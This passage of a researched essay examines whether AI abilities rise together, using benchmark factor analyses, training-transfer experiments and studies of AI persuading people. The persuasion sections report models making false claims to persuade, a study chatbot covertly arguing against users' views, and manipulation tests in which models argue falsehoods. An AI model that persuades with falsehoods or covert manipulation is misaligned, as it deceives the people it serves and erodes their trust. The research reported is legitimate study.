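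| Model | Deep world: shared ability | Contingent world: training in each skill | Mathematics | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

Each unit is worth 20 points in both worlds, so the scores are identical. Every correlation is 1, and the first component accounts for all the variance. No analysis of this table could show which world the scores came from.

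Suppose a developer trains a copy of model C on mathematics alone until it scores 90. In the deep world, this is possible only if the shared ability rises to 4 units, which also raises coding to 95 and persuasion to 85. In the contingent world, coding and persuasion stay at 75 and 65. Telling the two worlds apart requires a training experiment like this, since a larger table of scores would not settle the matter.

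The real world is probably somewhere between the two. Epoch notes that early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks, which suggests a deep link between abilities. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data suggests a more contingent link, though it is only weak evidence, as with the Excel lessons.

As an indirect test, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that models haven't practised and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training.

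Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to such a test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, where the test-taker picks the missing piece of a grid of patterns, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint of a separate ability.

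### Putting people on the same scale

The general factor is calculated from differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness that they all share. Mathematics and persuasion scores could be perfectly correlated across models even if every model were a worse persuader than a ten-year-old.

Haznitrama and colleagues found differences of this kind when they gave people and models the same tasks. In one task, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held one yet. People did slightly worse when they had to remember their earlier moves and were almost perfect when they could see them. The models always had a record of their moves, yet several did very badly when the boxes appeared only as pictures. On one version of the task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 with an added description in words. For eight of the ten models, all but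 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the conditions that were hard for people were not the ones that were hard for the models. Only eleven people took part in the study.

A statistical model from September 2026 analyzes people and AI systems together. It extends Epoch's equation from one ability to four. Every test-taker has a value for each ability, and every benchmark has a weight for how much it draws on each. To predict a score, the model multiplies each ability by the benchmark's weight for it, adds the four products and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve then converts the result into a score between what guessing would earn (25% on a test with four options per question) and 100%. Because the equation adds the products, great strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

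The builders named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it. The human groups ranged from average people to committees of experts.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
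| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The same systems were ahead of expert committees on one measure and behind individual experts on another. This is compatible with a strong general factor among models, since abilities can improve together from very different starting points. The science result also means less than it seems to. Skilled generalists score 22% on one of the main science benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. To outscore them, a model needs to recall facts from many specialities, which is very different from doing research.

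The data are sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and about six scores for a typical test-taker. Repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes until the researchers added the assumptions that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every axis and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but they build in some of the result that abilities rise together. Even with them, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, though the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence in those four. The four-axis version predicted held-back scores much better than a version with one ability, so one number is probably too few once people are in the data, but the exact positions of the test-takers on the axes are much less certain than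 that.

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues reduces such a profile to one number. If z is the model's capped distance from the human average on each of N tests, and z̄ is the average of those distances, the formula is:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar z\right)^2}$$

A model gets an index of 0 if it is equally far above people on every test, or equally far below them on every test. With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the two values, so Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.99 and −1.02) has an index of 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro (2.29 and 0.47) has an index of 0.91.

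This drop is weak evidence of a trend because both tests have a maximum score. The mathematics test has 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers. A perfect score would raise its z-score only to 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles would give a z-score of 1.57. Any model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47, however uneven its other abilities are.

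A third test could also reverse the comparison. Suppose the older model scored half a standard deviation above the human average on a test of persuasion, and the newer one scored one standard deviation below it. The older model's index would then be 1.23 and the newer one's 1.35, so the newer model would be more jagged.

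## Training experiments: whether practice at mathematics improves other skills

A training experiment is needed to distinguish one general ability from many separately acquired skills. Two copies of a model have the same size, age and pre-training, so if only one practises mathematics, a large difference between their later scores must come from that practice. Since 2025, several groups have run this experiment on small open models. Practice at mathematics usually improves some other tasks with checkable answers, but it improves conversation much less. Surprisingly, practice at conversation can improve mathematics about as much as practice at mathematics does.

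### Separating the questions from the reward

Models trained on mathematics and models trained on conversation differ in both their training questions and the source of their rewards, which is an automatic check in mathematics and a reward model in conversation. Comparing them therefore doesn't separate the effects of the two differences. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *Where and What to Reward?*. Their main starting point was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They drew 5,000 prompts (questions or requests) from each of three collections: competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, and ordinary chatbot requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong.

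The reward model never received the known answers, even for mathematics problems. Chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them. Everything else stayed nearly the same, including the learning algorithm and the number of prompts. Each run took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

Three of the tests are enough to show the pattern. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday requests. Another language model judges whether each answer is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for answer length.

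| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Automatic check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat practice raised the mathematics score almost exactly as much as mathematics practice did, although only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. The two scores differed by three problems out of 500, less than the ten-problem difference between two runs of another configuration. Chat practice improved conversation much more, raising the AlpacaEval win rate to 61.2%, compared with 29.9% for mathematics practice.

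A simple ratio makes the asymmetry easier to see:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{\text{gain from practice at the other skill}}{\text{gain from practice at the skill itself}}$$

The share is 93% (7.6/8.2) from chat to MATH500 and 45% (25.6/56.9) from mathematics to AlpacaEval. The share from mathematics is higher, at 71%, on Arena-Hard, another conversation test.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model has learned from human preferences to favour correctness and sound reasoning to some extent. A model trained on chat requests is therefore rewarded partly for reasoning well and partly for other qualities people like. An automatic check gives the same reward to a curt answer and a helpful one, provided the final number is right.

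The middle rows of the table fit this explanation. When the model trained on web questions, replacing the automatic check with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and left mathematics scores about the same. When it trained on mathematics problems, the same change added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a reader would care about. So the model needed both a reward that measures conversational quality and prompts whose answers can differ in that quality. More practice on checkable questions didn't make up for lacking these. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with an automatic check on 46 times as many web questions, reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

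The conversation scores call for some caution because a language model supplied the reward and another judged the answers. Chat practice may therefore partly have taught the model to write answers that other models rate highly. When Yin and colleagues switched the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the win rates fell to 8.9% after mathematics practice and 21.9% after chat practice. The order stayed the same, but the absolute scores depend on the judge. An answer that a judge prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's also might not persuade anyone.

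### How much of the gain was new ability

The 45% figure probably overstates how much the model learned about conversation from mathematics. About a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on Arena-Hard ran until they hit the length limit, so any training that gets it to stop after answering will raise its conversation scores.

To check the results on a model that can already hold a conversation, Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. They also repeated some on a larger base model.

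| Starting model | MATH500: start | After mathematics | After chat | AlpacaEval 2: start | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

Mathematics practice raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, a transfer share of 17%. The models differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that most of the base models' conversational gain came from learning to answer at all.

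Better formatting is less likely to explain the mathematics gains. On MATH500, 1.8% of the 4-billion-parameter base model's answers had sound reasoning but a badly formatted result. The share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics practice and to 20.0% after chat practice.

But training may improve reasoning by making the model use an existing ability more reliably. Yin and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each of 90 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. On average, the base model solved 7.7% of the problems per attempt, and the mathematics-trained model solved 14.3%. The base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, and the trained model solved 38.9%. So the base model could already solve a third of the problems occasionally, and much of the effect of training was to make success more frequent.

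The amount of practice needed fits the same explanation. After only 1,000 chat prompts, the model had reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, and more prompts raised neither score much. Its AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that practice at either mathematics or code improved both, and similarly attributes this to planning and checking that make better use of existing abilities, rather than to new knowledge.

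On the elicitation view of post-training that Lambert described, the transfer is less impressive than it first appears. Chat practice and mathematics practice may both only draw out mathematics that the model learned in pre-training. If so, a skill that pre-training barely covered should benefit much less.

### Skills that pre-training covers thinly

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one domain at a time. They used 3,000 examples from each of six domains in Guru, a training collection they built. Mathematics, code and science improved after practice in other domains. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program would output without running it) barely improved unless the model practised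 them directly.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model from another group, was trained mainly on mathematics. It beat the full Guru model on MATH500 by 89.8 to 86.0, but scored 0.5 to Guru's 45.2 on zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 examples per domain. One of its tests used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

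| Practice | MATH500 | Knights and knaves | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Mixed puzzles | +18.2 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice at almost anything seems to help mathematics, but only practice at a puzzle helps much with that puzzle. The gains in the mathematics column are probably inflated. In these runs the model started at around 40% on MATH500, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model on the same test. Much of the 18-to-26-point gain may therefore be recovery from a low starting score caused by things like answer format and sampling. The science results have a similar problem, because mathematics practice raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

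Both groups explain their results by how often each domain appears in the pre-training text. This is plausible, but neither group varied that text, so it remains a guess. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one on text that includes the logic puzzles and one on text without them, and then give both the same practice at mathematics.

Results from Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 programs that generate endless puzzles, appear to conflict with this. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Practice at algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. Practice at games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, but raised its score on a game it hadn't practised only from 0 to 3.3%. The games practice may have helped with algebra by teaching the model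 a habit of working step by step.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because algebra is common in pre-training text and algebra scores rose with every kind of practice, as we would expect from the Guru results. Algebra practice itself added less than a point on games and lowered scores on a test of abstract visual patterns by 2.3 points. Some results fit this explanation less well. For example, logic practice raised scores on one category of pattern-recognition tasks from 11.6% to 24.9%, and there is no obvious reason to think those tasks are common on the internet.

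Mathematics practice improved conversation much less than chat practice did, even though the internet is full of conversation. Plenty of examples in pre-training may be necessary for a skill to improve easily through mathematics practice, but they don't seem to be enough when the reward doesn't depend on the qualities that skill requires. This gives some reason to doubt that persuasion would improve easily, as it ought to on the pre-training explanation alone, since the internet is also full of people arguing.

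### Whether mathematics practice harms code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, report that mathematics practice helps with puzzles and often hurts coding. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model practised on a standard set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 9.1% to 24.1% on puzzles and fell from 67.5% to 60.6% on coding. Other papers report gains in coding. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), mathematics practice alone improved coding in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In *Magistral* (2025), by the French company Mistral, a 24-billion-parameter model gained 15.6 points on a hard programming test from practice on mathematics alone, and 17.5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, from practice on code alone.

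Much of the disagreement seems to come from answer format. The fall that Li and colleagues found was an average over two programming tests. Scores on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while scores on MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. When Li and colleagues changed only the template (the standard wording around each question) for a model trained on puzzles, its MBPP score was 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4%. A difference in template could easily cause a drop of 25 points.

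The puzzle gain has a similar weakness. Most of it came from zebra puzzles, on which the base model scored 0.3% before training and 21.5% after mathematics practice. Code practice raised that score further, to 31.2%, and Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the model scored 31.5% with no extra practice. The knights-and-knaves results are better evidence for transfer, because mathematics practice raised the base model's score from 17.9% to 26.7% and the instruction-trained model's from 10.1% to 25.0%.

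The difficulty of the practice problems also matters, so two laboratories could both train models on mathematics and reach opposite conclusions about the effect on coding. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on the AIME mathematics test (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on the HumanEval coding test (73.1% against 82.3%), and its coding performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

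The training method matters even more. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers, and the others learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Both methods improved mathematics scores. On tests of conversation, following instructions and everyday facts, reinforcement raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the style of the solutions.

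A model that learns by reinforcement practises on its own answers, so training mostly makes some of its existing habits more common. Training by imitation shifts a model towards another model's way of writing, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that word choice changed much more in models trained by imitation than in those trained by reinforcement. A survey that mixes the two kinds of model would find, without contradiction, that mathematics practice helps some and harms others.

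Researchers also disagree about why training on mathematics improves coding. *AceReason-Nemotron* attributes the gain mainly to programming problems that contain algebra or counting, in which case it would hardly count as transfer. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* rejects this explanation and attributes the gain to better planning and checking, which could in principle also help with tasks much further from mathematics.

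### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested some of those more distant tasks. They took a small model that could already reason at length and trained copies of it on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or subjects that depend more on knowledge. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code but got worse on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models trained on mathematics or code gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge tests.

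The starting model may explain part of the difference from Yin and colleagues' results. A raw base model improves at many tasks as soon as it learns to answer properly and reason in steps. The model that Hu and colleagues trained could already do both, so that easy general gain was no longer available. They also found that the gap between mathematics and everything else widened with further practice, which is expected if the general benefits come early.

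This is weak evidence against broad transfer, because even direct practice didn't improve the knowledge scores. The copy trained on 40,000 knowledge questions also got worse at the knowledge tests. With only 1.5 billion parameters, the model may not have known enough law or medicine for better reasoning to help. The knowledge copy did improve at mathematics, so the asymmetry is in the same direction as the one between chat and mathematics.

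### Training at larger scale

Large developers rarely publish experiments this well controlled, because they train on many domains at once, but their reports show the effects of much more practice on bigger models. Mistral trained its larger Magistral model by reinforcement on text problems in mathematics and code. According to *Magistral*, the model's score on one test of questions presented as images rose by 12 points, to 52.1%, though the training contained no images. Its score for following instructions rose only from 86.8 to 87.4, and its score for using software tools from 87.2 to 87.4. The extra reasoning helped on questions that called for reasoning and left the other skills almost unchanged.

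*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports broader gains from training on more than 100,000 multi-step coding tasks. The training also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning, as well as its performance on other multi-step tasks. At NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-Cascade* that training on human preferences before any mathematics or code greatly improved the model's reasoning, which supports the finding about chat and mathematics.

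The Chinese company DeepSeek found a limit to such gains. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on code and web search alone did not raise the model's scores on several other tests of software tool use. Training on a varied set of invented tasks did raise them, even though the tools in the tests were new to the model. DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 small environments containing 4,417 such tasks. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depended on the price of the second night's hotel.

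The same report describes a version of the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics "without targeted training". The skills transferred only a short distance, since the training data already included competitive programming. The invented tasks are better evidence that skill can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but that transfer required deliberately varied practice. DeepSeek also chose only tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, which excludes persuasion.

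## Persuasion: how machines came to out-argue experts

By 2026, commercial language models could change more minds in typed conversation than champion debaters or professional fundraisers could. The training behind the models' recent gains in mathematics and code gives little reason to expect this, because it relies on answers that can be checked automatically, and persuasion has no such check. How far the result supports the claim that intelligence implies broad competence depends on why the models were more persuasive.

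### What made models more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The persuasive effect averaged about 9 points, measured as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

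Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with 1.59 more points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell whether the extra persuasiveness was a goal or a side effect.

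Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no measurable difference. On commercial models the reward model added only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

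Tailoring the argument to the individual listener, the technique many people fear most, moved opinion by only 0.43 points more. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the argument in moral terms, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the bare instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

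Many of those claims were false. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

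### Debaters, fundraisers and donors

Models were already more persuasive than ordinary people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human partners who could earn a bonus for persuading, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong.

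In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments used ten UK policy questions and the same kind of before-and-after rating. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

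| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 entrants over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

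The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

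In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, quotes the study's first version, in which the AI's lead over the canvassers was 10.8 pence instead of 14.7 and its effect was nearly three times theirs.

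### Holding the machine to human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

The delay was easy to impose, since the software could hold each message back for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models with instructions to write 51 words tended to drift above or below that. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

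$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar E - p_t\,\bar M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here ℓ is the day's target length, Ē the intended average length, M̄ the model's average so far, and p the share of planned conversations finished. Suppose a model has averaged 61 words at the halfway point and the goal is 51. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring its overall average to 51 by the end.

In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place.

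| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The debaters' first gap is 6.0 here and 4.6 in the earlier table because this table compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The coached debaters and the restricted AI differed by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. So the AI's lead over the best human persuaders disappeared once it had to write at their length and speed. The test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

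The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. On 100-point scales, listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by 7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive largely because it can fit in more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

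The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to only four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose better ones.

Evidence also conflicts on whether instructing a model to use information makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models and found no overall benefit. With GPT-5, the instruction cut the share of listeners who changed sides from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points above the control group. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far opinions moved in these conversations, but suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative,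 was associated with much larger shifts. Neither study assigned the number of claims at random, so conversations with many claims may have been persuasive partly because of some other quality.

### Expert skill or fast typing

The tie at human speed suggests that machines may win simply because they recall facts instantly and type faster than anyone can, which are both advantages in a text chat. The rules of the experiment may also have helped them, since nobody could paste in prepared text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer. If so, the result resembles Deep Blue's victory, where enormous speed made up for whatever the machine lacked. It would also fit a prediction that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

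But speed explains only the AI's lead over the debaters, not why it still matched them when slowed down. Deep Blue would have been hopeless at chess if held to Kasparov's two positions a second. The slowed-down AI, writing messages as short as the debaters' own, matched people who had reached the top of competitive debating, had practised against it, and stood to earn more if they did well. It also moved opinion about twice as far as laypeople did.

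Commercial models reached that level of skill in the 2026 experiments with only written instructions and no extra training by the researchers. The skill most likely came from pre-training and from post-training on human preferences, both of which developers use to make a generally useful assistant. Some developers may also have trained their models on persuasion without saying so, but the simplest explanation is that a good general language model can already argue in writing as well as an expert, and that its speed then let it outperform the experts.

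This supports the broad-competence claim, although persuasion is a skill that the internet documents unusually well. Training specifically on persuasion still helps, at least for models that start out weak: it raised the small Llama model from 6 points to 9.

### Willing listeners and fading effects

All of these conversations took place in text, between strangers, with listeners who had agreed to take part for pay. Human persuaders may do better face to face, where tone and status matter, or when the listener already trusts them. The stakes were also low. A general deciding whether to surrender has far more to lose than a participant with a £1 bonus at stake, and may refuse to read the messages at all.

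The effects faded too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

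Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying information about the issue worked best on opinions and worst on signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. A weak link is plausible, though, because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

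Persuasion may be hardest when the listener came for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

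The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. To illustrate these effects, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a referendum. The covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

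Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never saw it mentioned. When it came up, the sentences naming the policy typically ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who received the argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after an open conversation. This fits the throughput result, since a chatbot limited to passing remarks can't use its main advantage. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company willing to push harder might persuade users more. But even the restrained version made users more likely to think the service was biased and less inclined to keep using it.

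### Whether more capable models persuade better

If persuasion comes with general ability, more capable models should usually be more persuasive. This is roughly true among weak models. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Larger models did better, but most of their advantage disappeared once the analysis adjusted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The leading models already had perfect scores on these criteria, so the study predicted that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive.

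That forecast was about single messages. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A ceiling on the persuasiveness of single messages was a poor guide to how persuasive the same models could already be in conversation.

Among leading models, persuasiveness is only loosely linked to general ability. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found that all seven models they tested were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models came first overall and xAI's Grok 4 came last. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7. Yet Grok 4 did well on ordinary benchmarks. Its developer had reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, about double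 the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. For the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, far below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found between ordinary benchmarks. Seven of the models came first on at least one test.

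The low figure combines two kinds of test with quite different results. The five tests of open, honest persuasion correlated fairly well with each other, at 0.56, and their correlations with a measure of general capability ranged from 0.50 to 0.90. The three tests of manipulation hardly agreed with anything. In one of them, a model has to write paragraphs that convince another model of something false, and the more capable models scored worse.

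Those models often refused the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of defending it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low manipulation score can therefore mean that the developer trained the model to decline, and a forecaster who took it as a lack of skill would badly underestimate what the model could do without that training.

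Most of these tests use a language model as the listener, usually GPT-4.1 mini, and what convinces it may not convince a person. Still, together with the experiments on people, they support a moderate correlation between general ability and skill at honest argument. The correlation is not strong enough to identify the best persuader from benchmark scores, but the broad-competence claim requires only that highly capable models be highly persuasive. In text, even Grok 4 was more persuasive than the campaign advertisements.

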